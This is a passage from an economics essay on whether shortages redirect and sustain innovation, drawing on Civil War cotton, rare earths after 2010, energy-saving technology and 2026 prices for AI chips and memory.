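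Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more plentiful relative to American cotton, but each had been only about 3% of British imports, and people in the trade thought them too minor to justify new machines. Their relative prices stayed low, except that the Egyptian price rose when the harvest was poor. Without new machines, Indian cotton would probably have stayed cheap too.

The price recovery began before gin patents peaked, which is a little awkward. Hanlon answers that inventors had already patented many improvements to carding and opening machines by then. Merchants could also store cotton for up to a year, so they had reason to buy once they expected better machines. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the price evidence depend partly on what merchants foresaw, and the patent evidence is firmer.

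Inventors also had reason to expect a long shortage, since many people in Britain doubted that the South could grow as much cotton without slavery. In August 1862, *The Economist* predicted that Southern cotton would be scarcer and more expensive "for some time to come and perhaps for ever". Inventors might have produced far fewer gins if everyone had expected the blockade to end within a few months.

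Hanlon cannot rule out another explanation, that machine makers improved their designs simply by building and repairing machines for Indian cotton once the mills had switched to it. Atkinson and Stiglitz described this kind of learning through use, and it would produce much the same pattern of patents as deliberate research. Either way, the shortage changed what people invented, but if learning through use was the main cause, the price affected invention by changing what the mills bought.

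### Rare earths after 2010

Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use, often in tiny amounts, in magnets, catalysts, batteries and lasers. China mined 98% of the world's supply in 2009. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the rest of the year by 72%, and in September it reportedly halted shipments to Japan in retaliation for Japan's detention of a Chinese fishing boat captain. By the time prices peaked in 2011, terbium and europium had risen 10-fold and cerium 45-fold. China dropped the quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

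In *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (2025, revised March 2026), Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues measured how exposed each manufacturing industry was to rare earths. For each element, they multiplied the amount an industry used, directly or through its suppliers, by an expert rating of how hard the element was to replace with 2008 technology. Dysprosium, which is used in the magnets of electric motors, is among the hardest to replace, and samarium is among the easiest. The researchers then used GPT-4 to search the titles and abstracts of about 30,000 rare-earth patents from around the world for those that improved the use of rare earths or avoided them, and to match each of these to an industry.

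Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average (a typical gap between industries) had 7.4% more of these patents after 2010. In China, where manufacturers still had plentiful rare earths, there was no clear effect. Outside China, the more exposed industry's annual export growth also rose by 0.35 percentage points relative to the average industry's from 2002–2009 to 2010–2018. Its productivity also grew relatively faster. *When supply shocks to essential inputs spur innovation*, a 2025 column based on an earlier version of the work, puts the productivity gain in Japan at half a percentage point a year.

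Rare earths are a very small part of most manufacturers' costs, which limits the reward for using less of them, as Binswanger's model implies. This may explain why patents rose only 7.4% when the price rose 45-fold.

All of these figures compare one industry with another. They would look the same if the export limits hurt every manufacturer outside China but hurt the exposed industries less, as Alfaro and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison is good evidence that research changed direction, but it can't show whether manufacturing as a whole gained or lost.

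A rival explanation is the growth of electric cars and wind turbines, which use rare-earth magnets and were attracting research anyway. To allow for this, Alfaro and colleagues control for the total number of patents in each industry and region. The rise in rare-earth patents also faded after 2015, when China lifted its limits, although interest in electric cars did not. At least one applicant, the Korean firm Daesung Electric, cited "the recent increase of the rare earth price" when it applied for a patent on a position sensor that needed no rare-earth magnet, about a year after prices peaked.

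The patent total is a loose measure of rare earths saved. One patent that the language model classed as improving the use of rare earths is for golf balls, made of rubber that manufacturers produce with a neodymium catalyst, and it seems unlikely to be a response to a trade dispute. Errors like this would not by themselves create a jump after 2010 in the most exposed industries. Governments may also have contributed. The study controls for how heavily each government subsidized an industry before the shock, but it would count any research programs that governments started because of the shock as part of the response. That may not matter much to a forecaster, but it would mean that policy, rather than price, prompted some of the research.

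### Two routes out of a shortage

Cotton and rare earths fit the two kinds of response in Acemoglu's theory. British mills could make similar cloth from Indian or American cotton, so the two were substitutes. Inventors worked on Indian cotton, which was easier to get, and did little to make American cotton go further. The economist Douglas Irwin estimated the elasticity of substitution between them at 1.96. At 2, Acemoglu's formulas predict that the relative price of Indian cotton would return to its starting level, which is close to what happened. Hanlon's own estimates of the elasticity are above 5.5. At that value, Indian cotton should have ended up far more expensive relative to American cotton than before the war, but these estimates are too imprecise to be strong evidence.

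Rare earths are harder to replace, and inventors concentrated on needing less of them. Alfaro and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between rare earths and labor is below 1 in 8 of 12 manufacturing industries, with a low of 0.77 for transport equipment. In the other four, the elasticity is above 1, with a high of 1.39 for textiles, and their model predicts that expensive rare earths turn research toward saving labor instead.

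Those estimates are not an independent test of the theory. Alfaro and colleagues inferred each elasticity from how patents responded to prices, using a model in which research on rare earths rises with their price only if the elasticity is below 1. If an industry's rare-earth patents rose with the price, the model necessarily implied that rare earths were hard to replace in that industry. The expert ratings of each element are better evidence because chemists and engineers based them on the technology available before the shock.

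The two routes are also harder to separate than the theory suggests. The study counts a motor that uses less dysprosium and a motor that uses none as the same kind of invention. When companies discussed rare-earth innovation on calls with investors, they mostly talked about substitution. So a shortage of an input that is hard to replace can lead inventors to make it replaceable, and more efficient use of rare earths was only part of the response after 2010.

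### Energy prices and energy-saving inventions

Economists have many more years of data from oil shocks, but the comparisons are less clean because expensive energy affects nearly every industry at once. Popp (1999), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, collected American patents from 1970 to 1994 in 22 groups of energy technology. Half covered energy supply, such as solar power, and half covered demand, such as reusing waste heat from factories. Popp measured each group's share of all American patents so that a general rise or fall in patenting would not distort the result.

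In most groups, patents jumped during the energy crises of the 1970s. Patenting followed the current year's energy price most closely, and its link to past prices weakened quickly with each year further back. This response is surprisingly fast for research, though an inventor can apply for a patent long before a product is ready to sell.

Patenting in most groups peaked in the late 1970s, even though energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp's explanation is diminishing returns: inventors had used up the more promising ideas, so each further project was likely to produce less. Popp estimated how useful existing knowledge in a field was to later inventors from the citations that patents make to earlier patents. Both this usefulness and energy prices had strong effects on patenting. Higher prices can therefore draw research toward a problem, but that research may still decline while the shortage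 is getting worse.

Ley, Stucki and Woerter estimated the size of the response using industry-level data on energy prices and patents for 18 OECD countries over 30 years. When energy prices averaged 10% higher over the previous five years, industries produced 3.4% more green inventions. The ratio of green inventions to others rose by 4.8%, which may mean that some of the green research replaced other research. They also found that the effect of prices grows as the lag gets longer, whereas Popp found the closest link with current prices. The two studies cover different technologies and use different methods, so the length of the delay is less certain than the direction of the effect.

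The delay matters because inventing is slower than switching to something that already exists. Popp (1998) estimated how much energy new patents saved in 13 energy-intensive industries, then simulated a 10% tax on energy. In the simulation, firms saved more energy in the short run by replacing it with other inputs than through induced innovation, but induced innovation saved much more in the long run because each year's inventions add to those of earlier years.

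#### Air conditioners and water heaters

Patents can't show whether an idea reached customers. Newell, Jaffe and Stavins, in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change* (1999), looked at what shops sold. They gathered the prices and features of 735 room air conditioners, 275 central air conditioners and 415 gas water heaters, mostly from old Sears catalogs, going back as far as 1958.

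They estimated how much a model with a given capacity and energy use cost to make in each year. This let them separate three kinds of change. Manufacturers might learn to make products both cheaper to build and cheaper to run, a change in the overall rate of innovation. Saving energy might become cheaper relative to saving on construction, a change in the direction of innovation. Or manufacturers might offer more efficient models they already knew how to make.

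Newell and colleagues found no effect of energy prices on the overall rate of innovation. Prices affected the direction of innovation for some products but not others, and they changed which of the feasible models manufacturers offered. The table gives their estimates of how much each cause contributed to the rise in average energy efficiency after 1973. The estimates do not add up exactly to the total because the causes interact.

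| | Room air conditioners, 1973–93 | Central air conditioners, 1973–88 | Gas water heaters, 1973–93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total rise in efficiency | 29.7% | 58.9% | 11.2% |
| Due to energy prices | 8.2% | 16.1% | 5.1% |
| Due to efficiency standards | 7.1% | none in force | 7.6% |
| Due to neither | 12.7% | 36.8% | −1.1% |

Energy prices account for between 27% and 46% of the improvement. That share includes gains from efficient models that manufacturers could already have made, so the share due to new inventions is smaller. For air conditioners, the largest part of the gain had no measurable link to prices or standards. Some of it may have come from government research or other influences outside the data.

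The response also took years. Manufacturers needed about one and a half to two years to redesign a single model, and longer for a whole product line. In the best-fitting estimates, a change in energy prices affected the efficiency of central air conditioners for one year afterwards, of water heaters for three years and of room air conditioners for five.

#### Car makers and path dependence

Car makers can respond to expensive fuel by developing alternatives to the combustion engine. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues studied car makers' patents in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016). According to Alfaro and colleagues' summary, firms that faced higher fuel prices, including taxes, shifted their innovation toward clean technologies. What firms invented also depended on their own past research and on the knowledge others had built up around them, a pattern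 called path dependence.

Path dependence can delay a response to scarcity. A company with decades of experience in combustion engines has skilled people and unfinished ideas in that field, and a rise in fuel prices must outweigh those advantages before the company changes course. British machine makers faced a similar obstacle with gins because they started with almost no experience in them. Path dependence can also make a response outlast the shortage. Patents for the machines suited to Indian cotton may have stayed above normal until 1867, two years after the war ended, which Hanlon considers consistent with path dependence.

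### Where research did not follow the price

For room air conditioners, Newell and colleagues found almost no response to energy prices before manufacturers had to print energy use on a label. On their scale, 1 is the response expected if manufacturers offered the efficiency that minimizes a typical buyer's costs. The estimate was 0.001 before labels and 1.175 afterward, though the earlier figure is imprecise. For water heaters, it rose from 0.33 to 0.58. Buyers who could not see how much energy a model used may not have paid extra for an efficient one, which would have given manufacturers little reason to design it.

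Labels may not be the whole explanation, because central air conditioners had none during the period and still responded strongly. They cost more, so perhaps buyers looked into running costs anyway. Still, the electricity price was visible all along, and for years it seems not to have affected the design of room air conditioners. This is a failure of the first premise more than of the second. Buyers paid for the scarce input but manufacturers chose the research, and without labels the buyers' interest in saving energy may not have reached the manufacturers.

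Three of the energy technologies in Popp's data did not follow energy prices either: fuel cells, waste as a fuel, and continuous casting, a way of making steel that wastes less energy and material. Each had other influences on it, so energy prices alone would have been a poor predictor. Landfill space was running out in the 1980s, so there was more waste to burn. Electric utilities had built too many large plants and wanted small units they could add one at a time, which suited fuel cells. Continuous casting saves ore as well as energy, and patents for it rose with the price of ore.

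Farming is a weaker case for induced innovation than it once seemed. Hayami and Ruttan's comparison of Japan and the United States was the first large test, but Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode re-examined the American half in 1993 and found that changes in prices fitted the history of farm technology poorly. Long-run comparisons like this one are easy to get wrong because prices, crops, settlement and science all change together over 80 years, and there is no comparison group like Hanlon's 19 other kinds of machine.

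The evidence for the second premise is good when the shortage is sudden, large and likely to last, and when the people who choose the research bear its cost. It is much weaker for slow changes in price. None of these studies found that a shortage raised the overall rate of innovation, and the one that directly measured the rate, a study of household appliances, found no effect.

### Three tests of inducement

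These cases suggest three tests of whether a shortage induced an invention. The shift in research should follow the shortage, and it should be larger than any shift in comparable fields without one. The invention should also be one that would not have been made otherwise.

The first test, whether the invention followed the shortage, is the easiest to apply. Patents for machines suited to Indian cotton were not rising before 1861, and patenting in industries with high and low exposure to rare earths showed similar trends until 2010. The expected delay depends on the kind of work. Altering a carding machine took months, a new type of gin took two or three years, and a new line of appliances could take longer. Research may also begin before the price rises, if people see the shortage coming. But if a project was well under way before anyone expected a shortage, the shortage didn't cause it,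 however useful the result was.

Timing alone does not show that a shortage caused a rise in research, because research in a field can take off for many other reasons. Studies therefore need a comparison field that benefits from the same scientific advances and growth in demand but does not have the shortage. Hanlon compared cotton gins with other textile machines, which had the same customers and patent law. Alfaro and colleagues compared exposed industries with less exposed ones, and then with the same industries in China. Good comparison fields are rare when a shortage affects everybody, as expensive energy does. They are also less useful when inventions spread quickly, because firms that face no shortage soon adopt the methods it produced elsewhere.

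The third test is the hardest, since nobody can observe what inventors would have done without the shortage. Air conditioners were becoming more efficient for reasons other than energy prices, so an efficient model introduced in 1980 might have appeared whatever the price of electricity. Lithium-ion batteries can replace a type of battery that contains rare earths, but they were on sale long before 2010. A firm that switched to them after China limited exports was adopting a known technology, even if the shortage prompted the switch.

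One useful sign that a shortage caused research is that the research falls back when the shortage ends. Indian cotton's three categories made up about 4–6% of textile patents before the war, more than 15% during it, and 6% again by 1867. Rare-earth patents faded after 2015. If a general advance in technology had caused either rise, there would have been no particular reason for it to end with the shortage. This isn't conclusive, because research also falls when inventors run out of good ideas, as Popp believes they did while oil was still getting more expensive. An inventor's own statement, like Daesung's remark about magnet prices, helps settle an individual case, but few patents include one.

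Without the shortage, the invention would often still have come, but later. A shortage that brings an invention forward by two years has induced it in a limited sense. Users get the method two years early, but after that they are no better off than if the shortage had never happened, unless having the method early led them to something else.

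## Whether substitutes come in time and keep total progress up

A shortage can redirect research and still leave total progress below its trend. The research may fail or take too long, in which case the argument's third premise would be false. Or it may succeed on time but add less progress than the shortage takes away, in which case the fourth would be false. This section starts with the fourth premise because economists have worked it out in more detail.

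### When scarcity raises the level of technology

Besides claiming that American manufacturers chose labor-saving machines, Habakkuk thought that scarce labor made American technology advance faster than British technology. *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu, 2010) shows that whether this can happen depends on how technology affects the marginal product of labor, the extra output from one more worker. Acemoglu calls a technology strongly labor saving if advances in it lower that marginal product, and strongly labor complementary if they raise it. When labor becomes scarce, inventors advance strongly labor-saving technology more and strongly labor-complementary technology less.

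To see why, write G(L, θ) for the output of L workers using technology of level θ, and C(θ) for the cost of developing that technology. Its supplier picks the θ that makes G − C largest. The technology is strongly labor saving if

∂²G/∂L∂θ < 0

This quantity measures both how better technology changes the value of an extra worker and how an extra worker changes the value of better technology. If better machines make workers less valuable, then losing workers makes better machines more valuable, and the supplier develops them further.

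In the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula for output in growth economics, technology is always complementary to labor. Suppose output is θ√L, where θ is the level of technology and L is the amount of labor, and technology costs θ²/2 to develop. The supplier then chooses θ = √L. With one unit of labor, both θ and output are 1. If three quarters of the workers leave, the old technology would still produce 0.5. But the supplier now has fewer workers to equip and cuts θ to 0.5, which worsens the effect of the shortage by reducing output to 0.25.

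Machines that take over workers' tasks are the main example of strongly labor-saving technology. In one of Acemoglu's numerical examples, a minimum wage raises pay from 4 to 5 and cuts employment roughly in half, and θ, which measures how far machines have replaced people, rises from 0.75 to 0.80. Total output can increase despite the lost jobs if technology responds strongly enough.

Acemoglu notes that in most economic growth models, advances raise the marginal product of labor, so labor scarcity discourages them. In the earliest models of research-driven growth, a smaller workforce lowers the growth rate, and in later ones it lowers the level of technology. He calls it an open empirical question whether real technology behaves this way, and thinks the answer may differ between the Industrial Revolution and today. He also builds a model in which scarce labor permanently raises the growth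 rate, but only by assuming that replacing workers with machines adds to a stock of knowledge that every firm can use.

Even with the right kind of technology, scarcity helps only if there was already too little technology. When competing firms each choose and pay for their own technology, they already pick the level that maximizes net output, so a shortage cannot push them to a better one. This agrees with Christian's result that a firm loses from a price rise even after the best possible research. Acemoglu's result requires a supplier with market power, or firms that ignore how their research benefits others. Both are plausible in AI, where Nvidia dominates chip sales and labs learn from one another's methods.

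The mathematics of labor scarcity also applies to chips. The effect of a chip shortage on algorithm research depends on whether a better algorithm makes the next chip worth more or less to a laboratory. If algorithms multiply compute, and a model's value rises in proportion to effective compute, a better algorithm makes every chip worth more, so a shortage should discourage work on algorithms. If the value levels off fast enough, a shortage should encourage that work. The dividing line is a value that rises with the logarithm of effective compute, so that each doubling is worth the same amount and a shortage leaves the incentive unchanged.

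Power and chips can hardly replace each other, and in that case the theory predicts that a power shortage will speed up some research and slow down other research. The shortage should encourage designs that get more work from each kilowatt-hour, because they make an extra megawatt less valuable, and discourage faster chips that need more power, because they make it more valuable.

### American energy use after 1973

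American energy use after the first oil shock looks much like this. In *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (2021), Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson studied how the United States economized on fossil fuel. They treat output as made from two inputs, fossil energy and a bundle of capital and labor, each with its own technology. They use yearly data on quantities and prices to infer how fast each technology improved. An earlier version of the paper, *Energy-Saving Technical Change* (2012), gives these growth rates in detail.

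The calculation needs a value for σ, the elasticity of substitution between energy and the bundle, and uses the one at which both technologies change fairly smoothly. If σ were 0.8, energy-saving technology would have had to improve by 350% in a single year of the 1990s, which is absurd. The best estimate in the 2012 version is 0.004, which means almost no substitution from one year to the next. In *Unraveling the drivers of energy-saving technical change*, Känzig and Williamson used disruptions to the oil supply instead and got 0.026.

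With σ this low, Hassler and colleagues find that energy-saving technology improved by only 0.15% a year from 1949 to 1973, and by 2.44% a year from 1973 to 2009. It improved fastest between 1973 and 1981, at 3.69% a year. Between 1982 and 1998, when fuel prices were mostly falling, it slowed to 1.80%, still twelve times the rate before 1973. Fuel prices therefore can't fully explain the improvement. Shanker and Stern (2018), using data back to 1900, also note that the energy used per dollar of American output kept falling when energy prices stagnated or fell.

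When σ is close to zero, this measure of technology is nearly the same as output per unit of fossil energy, so a shift from manufacturing to services could look like invention. Känzig and Williamson found that the service sector's share of the economy grew throughout the period, with no jump in the 1970s, and that allowing for this growth hardly changed their results.

Technology for saving capital and labor did the opposite. It improved fairly quickly until about 1970 and then more slowly until the mid-1980s. Hassler and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off, in which the economy has a fixed amount of research and moved some of it to energy. The slowdown began a little before the oil shock, though, so something else must have started it. After smoothing out the short-term fluctuations, they fitted a line to the two growth rates, in percent a year:

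energy-saving growth = 2.26 − 1.23 × capital- and labor-saving growth

If the line is read as a set of available choices, one more point of energy-saving growth means giving up about 0.8 points of the other kind. By Kennedy's rule, that trade is worthwhile only if energy takes up about 45% of income, the share toward which their 2012 model heads. The actual share had been around 5% since the war. They wrote that their estimate would have to be wrong by more than a factor of ten for the model to produce a share like the historical one.

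Later versions moved a long way in that direction. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2019), in *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity*, put the long-run share a little below 10%. By the same rule, a point of energy saving then reduces other progress by only about 0.1 points. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), in *Finite Resources and the World Economy*, list the later parameter values, which can be used in the same equations to calculate a growth rate. The last row of the table shows what each set of estimates implies if energy never becomes scarce and all research goes into saving capital and labor.

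| | 2012 estimates | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Other progress given up per point of energy saving | 0.8 points | about 0.1 points |
| Energy's long-run share of income | 45% | a little below 10% |
| Long-run growth with finite fossil fuel | 1.1% a year | 1.9% a year |
| Long-run growth if energy never became scarce | 2.6% a year | 2.2% a year |

In this model, directed research keeps energy's share of income from climbing to 100% and lets consumption keep growing even though energy prices rise forever. Growth is still slower than it would be without the shortage, by about 1.5 percentage points a year on the early estimates and 0.3 on the later ones. The loss depends on the cost of redirecting research, and the same economists' estimates of that cost differ by a factor of about seven.

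The 2012 version also includes a case with a true substitute, such as coal or a renewable source, which is costly to produce but never runs out. Long-run growth is then 1.9% a year instead of 1.1%. In that model, finding a new source adds much more to growth than using the old one more efficiently, but it doesn't restore all the growth lost to scarcity.

These growth rates have the same weakness as Kennedy's frontier. The model assumes that a given amount of research produces the same percentage improvement forever. Hassler and colleagues themselves call it "a leap of faith" to project past research returns into the future.

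### Whether energy research displaced other research

Economists who build climate models have had to make assumptions about whether energy research draws researchers away from other fields. According to Popp and Newell's *Where does energy R&D come from?*, Nordhaus assumed in 2002 that the supply of researchers was fixed, so every new energy researcher had to leave some other field. Induced innovation made little difference in his model. Buonanno and colleagues assumed in 2003 that energy research and other research support each other, and they found a stronger effect. Much of the disagreement about how much induced innovation helps comes from this choice of assumption.

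Popp and Newell then looked at individual firms, matching their patents to their accounts. When alternative energy firms patented more in alternative energy, they patented less in other fields, but car makers showed no such effect. This may be because a firm with a small research staff has to drop one project to start another, while a large one can hire. The patents alone cannot confirm this explanation.

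These firms' alternative energy patents drew more citations from later patents than their other patents did, and from a wider range of technologies. If citations are a fair guide to usefulness, some firms replaced less valuable research with more valuable research. But Popp and Newell warn that taking researchers from other projects can reduce the total gain, because research usually benefits society more than other kinds of investment do.

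Känzig and Williamson used quarterly data from 1949 to 2022 to estimate how a sudden rise of close to 10% in energy prices affects the whole American economy. Output begins to fall after about a year. Energy-saving technology improves, also after a delay, while technology for saving capital and labor falls behind, which helps explain why output stays low for so long. The shortage induces innovation, as the theory predicts, but total progress still falls.

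They also found that price shocks account for about a third of the variation in energy-saving technology after eight years. Nearly all the rest comes from improvements they could not connect to energy prices, especially in the 1990s and early 2000s, when the government was running efficiency programs such as the Energy Star label. These improvements raised output while cutting energy use and displaced little other innovation.

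Känzig and Williamson define this second group as the improvement left over after they remove price shocks and general advances in technology, so it may include slow effects of the 1970s, or regulations that governments would never have passed if energy had stayed cheap. Still, the contrast between the two groups raises doubts about the idea of a fixed research staff. If energy research took researchers from other fields, it should have done so whatever prompted it. But other innovation declined mainly after price shocks, which also caused recessions, when firms have less money for research of any kind. In AI too, a shortage could hurt other research by shrinking budgets as well as by diverting people.

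### How much effort a steady trend can take

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. It held for decades even as engineers ran into one physical limit after another, so it is often cited as a trend that outlasts its obstacles. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that keeping up this pace had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, a workforce the size of the one in the early 1970s would by then have needed about 36 years for each doubling.

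"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports falling research productivity in every industry, product and group of firms it examined. According to the paper, exponential growth continues because research effort grows fast enough to offset the decline. Moore's law therefore supports extending a trend without knowing its drivers, but only while research funding keeps growing.

Shortages alone are unlikely to supply that growth in effort. An eighteenfold increase over a little more than 40 years is a doubling about every ten years. If a shortage leads a company to move enough people to double the research on one obstacle, that makes up for about ten years of declining research productivity, at the rate chip research was getting harder. The company then needs another doubling, which has to come from people it hasn't already moved. The semiconductor industry could keep hiring because its market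 kept growing, which has more to do with demand for chips than with a shortage of anything in them.

### Simon's case for shortages

The economist Julian Simon was much more optimistic. In *The Ultimate Resource* (1981), whose title refers to human ingenuity, he argued that growing populations and incomes make resources scarce for a while, which raises prices. High prices attract inventors and entrepreneurs. Many of them fail at their own expense, but in a free society some eventually succeed, and their solutions leave people better off than if the shortage had never happened.

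Simon's last step goes well beyond the theory of induced innovation. It requires discoveries that people had overlooked, or benefits that reach far beyond those who paid for the research. Britain's move from wood to coal is the kind of example that supports him. As firewood became expensive, people burned more coal. The mines flooded, and pumping them out gave the first steam engines a use. No one who switched to coal to keep warm could have counted the steam engine as part of the return.

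That chain of events took about a century and a half. The delay didn't matter for Simon's argument, which only needs substitutes to arrive eventually, but premise 3 has a deadline. If METR's time horizon stopped growing for two years while researchers looked for a substitute, it would end up nearly 50 times lower than its trend since 2023 predicts. The gap would remain even if growth resumed at its old pace, so closing it would require faster progress than before the shortage.

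In 1980, Simon offered to bet that raw materials would not become more expensive. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected population growth to exhaust resources, accepted with two colleagues. They chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and made an imaginary purchase of $200 worth of each. If the five together cost more after ten years, adjusted for inflation, Simon would pay the difference. If they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay. Over the decade, the world's population grew by more than 800 million, but the real prices of all five metals fell. In October 1990, Ehrlich sent Simon a check for $576.07.

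The result depended heavily on the dates. Simon would have won again in the 1990s but lost badly in the 2000s, when Chinese demand drove up metal prices. In 2010, Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski reran the bet for the ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won in more than half of them.

Simon's long-run view did better than that record suggests. Hassler and colleagues show that the prices of lead, zinc and copper had no visible upward trend after the Second World War, even though the world was using far more metal. Natural resource prices also swing about as much as the American stock market, so the winner of a ten-year bet depends largely on the year it starts. Fossil fuels fit Simon's view less well, since their real price rose one to two percent a year.

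A falling price is also weak evidence that anyone invented a substitute. Tin became cheaper in the 1980s partly because an international agreement that had propped up its price collapsed in 1985. Recessions and new mines lower metal prices too. The bet tested only whether five metals would become more expensive, not whether scarcity had led to inventions or whether people were better off because of it.

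### Need without technical opportunity

In 1979, David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg published the standard criticism of explaining invention by need. They reviewed well-known studies that credited most innovations to market demand, and objected that these studies used "need" so loosely that almost any successful product would qualify. Because people have endless needs, the existence of a need can't explain why an invention came when it did, or why so many other needs went unmet. Inventors also require the technical means. Rosenberg had earlier used medicine as an example. People were desperate for cures for infectious diseases for centuries, but no amount of money could have bought them before scientists understood bacteria.

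The mechanical cotton picker is a useful case because inventors knew what the machine had to do. Two inventors in Memphis patented a picker in 1850, and hundreds of other patents followed. International Harvester worked on the problem for decades before announcing a commercial machine in 1942, and it took until around 1970 for machines to pick nearly all American cotton. Grain farmers, by contrast, had been able to buy mechanical reapers since the 1840s.

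Cotton is much harder to harvest by machine than wheat. The bolls on one plant ripen over several weeks, so a machine has to pull the fiber from the open ones without crushing the others, and it also has to avoid filling the cotton with leaves. Inventors eventually managed this with rotating spindles that catch the fiber, but the machines worked well only with chemicals that strip the leaves, varieties that ripen all at once and gins that can clean dirtier cotton.

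Labor in the South was cheap for most of that time, so this is not a pure case of need without opportunity. Landowners also needed their workers for weeding, so they would have had to keep them even with a machine that picked. Sales rose quickly after the Second World War, once many farm workers had left for the cities, which fits the theory of induced innovation. Cheap labor helps explain why farmers were slow to buy a picker, but not why so many people who were trying to build one failed.

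The gins and carding machines that British firms supplied during the Civil War came much faster than the picker because engineers already knew how to build similar machines. The amount of necessary knowledge that exists when a shortage begins is therefore a better guide to how long a substitute will take than the urgency of the shortage. This favors Scott Alexander's expectation of a quick recovery only if the existing proposals don't depend on some further discovery.

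### Famous substitutes are a selected sample

Arguments for premise 3 often rest on a list of successes, such as kerosene for whale oil, coal for wood and synthetic rubber for natural rubber. Each is on the list because it worked, and a failed search leaves no product to remember. A substitute that arrived very late, like the mechanical cotton picker, can still be listed as a success.

This can greatly distort the record. Suppose that 100 industries run short of something and half of them find a substitute in time. If writers later remember 80% of the successes and 10% of the failures, they will know of 40 successes and 5 failures. The success rate will look like 89% when it was 50%.

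Such lists leave out the substitutes that failed, as the American rubber shortage shows. Japan's conquests in early 1942 cut the United States off from about 90% of its natural rubber, and within about two years synthetic rubber had largely replaced it. German chemists had developed the main type years before, so the wartime work was mostly building factories. The government also backed two plants that contain rubber, a desert shrub called guayule and a dandelion from the Soviet Union. Neither supplied much, and few people remember them.

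Those two failures would not matter to a forecaster, because one working substitute was enough to end the shortage. The failures that matter are the shortages and limits where every attempt failed, or where no one thought an attempt was worth funding. They are also the easiest to forget, because people get used to doing without. The airspeed record is unusual because people still keep track of it.

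A fairer sample would start with shortages that people predicted, then check each one on a date set in advance. The Simon–Ehrlich bet did this, with Ehrlich's side choosing metals they expected to run short. That makes it better evidence than a list of famous substitutes, even though luck played a large part in the outcome.

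## Whether shortages of chips, memory and power reach AI researchers as prices

Chips, memory and electricity are bought and sold, so the first premise should be easiest to confirm for them. All three ran short in 2025 and 2026, and their prices rose. But many AI researchers never pay those prices, and a data center would pay far more than the going price for extra electricity.

### Chip rents

The hourly rent of a GPU is the closest thing to a public scarcity price for compute, and it was still rising in early autumn 2026. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia models by 17 to 21% on October 1, according to Scott (2026), *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*. Rents began to fall in November. The table gives late-November figures from Ornn, which tracks actual transactions, as reported in SpaceX资讯 (2026), *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35%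 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*.

| Nvidia chip | Rent per hour | Fall from autumn peak |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | $6.53 | 16% |
| B200 | $9.07 | 8.8% |
| B300 | $10.87 | 24% |

SpaceX, now a major lessor of AI chips, cut its rents for small clusters of Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200 and B300) from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12, about what it charges big customers such as Anthropic and Google. Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX is offering them for early 2027 at around $5. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes the change as a sudden excess of supply.

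The shortage may not be over. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B200's implied rental price back up at $9.52 by November 28. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises as Smaller Deployments Get Cheaper* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive. Musk has an interest in the claim because he has chips to rent out, but it is plausible, since the largest training runs need thousands of chips with fast links between them.

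A single chip can have several prices at once. In mid-October, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour on one index, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Price swings of 20% within a month probably don't change much of the research that takes a year or two.

### Memory prices

Memory prices have risen more, and more steadily. AI servers mainly use DRAM, which holds the data a chip is working on, and NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off. DRAM contract prices rose about 80% in the second quarter of 2026 and 40% in the third, with another 20% estimated for the fourth, according to 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026). Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that the market researcher TrendForce expected a fourth-quarter rise of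 only 10 to 15% for ordinary DRAM. Either estimate implies that prices nearly tripled in nine months.

*New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Gangwar, 2026) summarizes a December 2026 forecast by IDC, another market researcher. Supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of the available DRAM and NAND capacity. IDC expects supply to stay tight through 2027, with relief only in the second half of 2028. *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (IT之家, 2026) reports that TrendForce expects DRAM prices to level off in the second half of 2027, and NAND to return to surplus with falling prices. A DRAM price that levels off at three times its old level is still a strong reason to use less, so the two DRAM forecasts conflict less than they seem to.

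In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimated that memory would take 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while their total capital spending grew by 98% and then 50%. If the total in 2025 was 100, spending on everything except memory would be 105 in 2026 and 95 in 2027. In 2027, the companies would therefore spend 50% more in total than in 2026, but about 9% less on processors, buildings and everything else. TrendForce has since lowered its forecast for memory sales, so 68% is probably too high. Still, memory's share of cost is so large that, by Kennedy's rule, it is one of the most attractive things to save. At a share of 47%, a method that needs 10% less memory cuts capital costs by 4.7%.

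### Power and the wait for a connection

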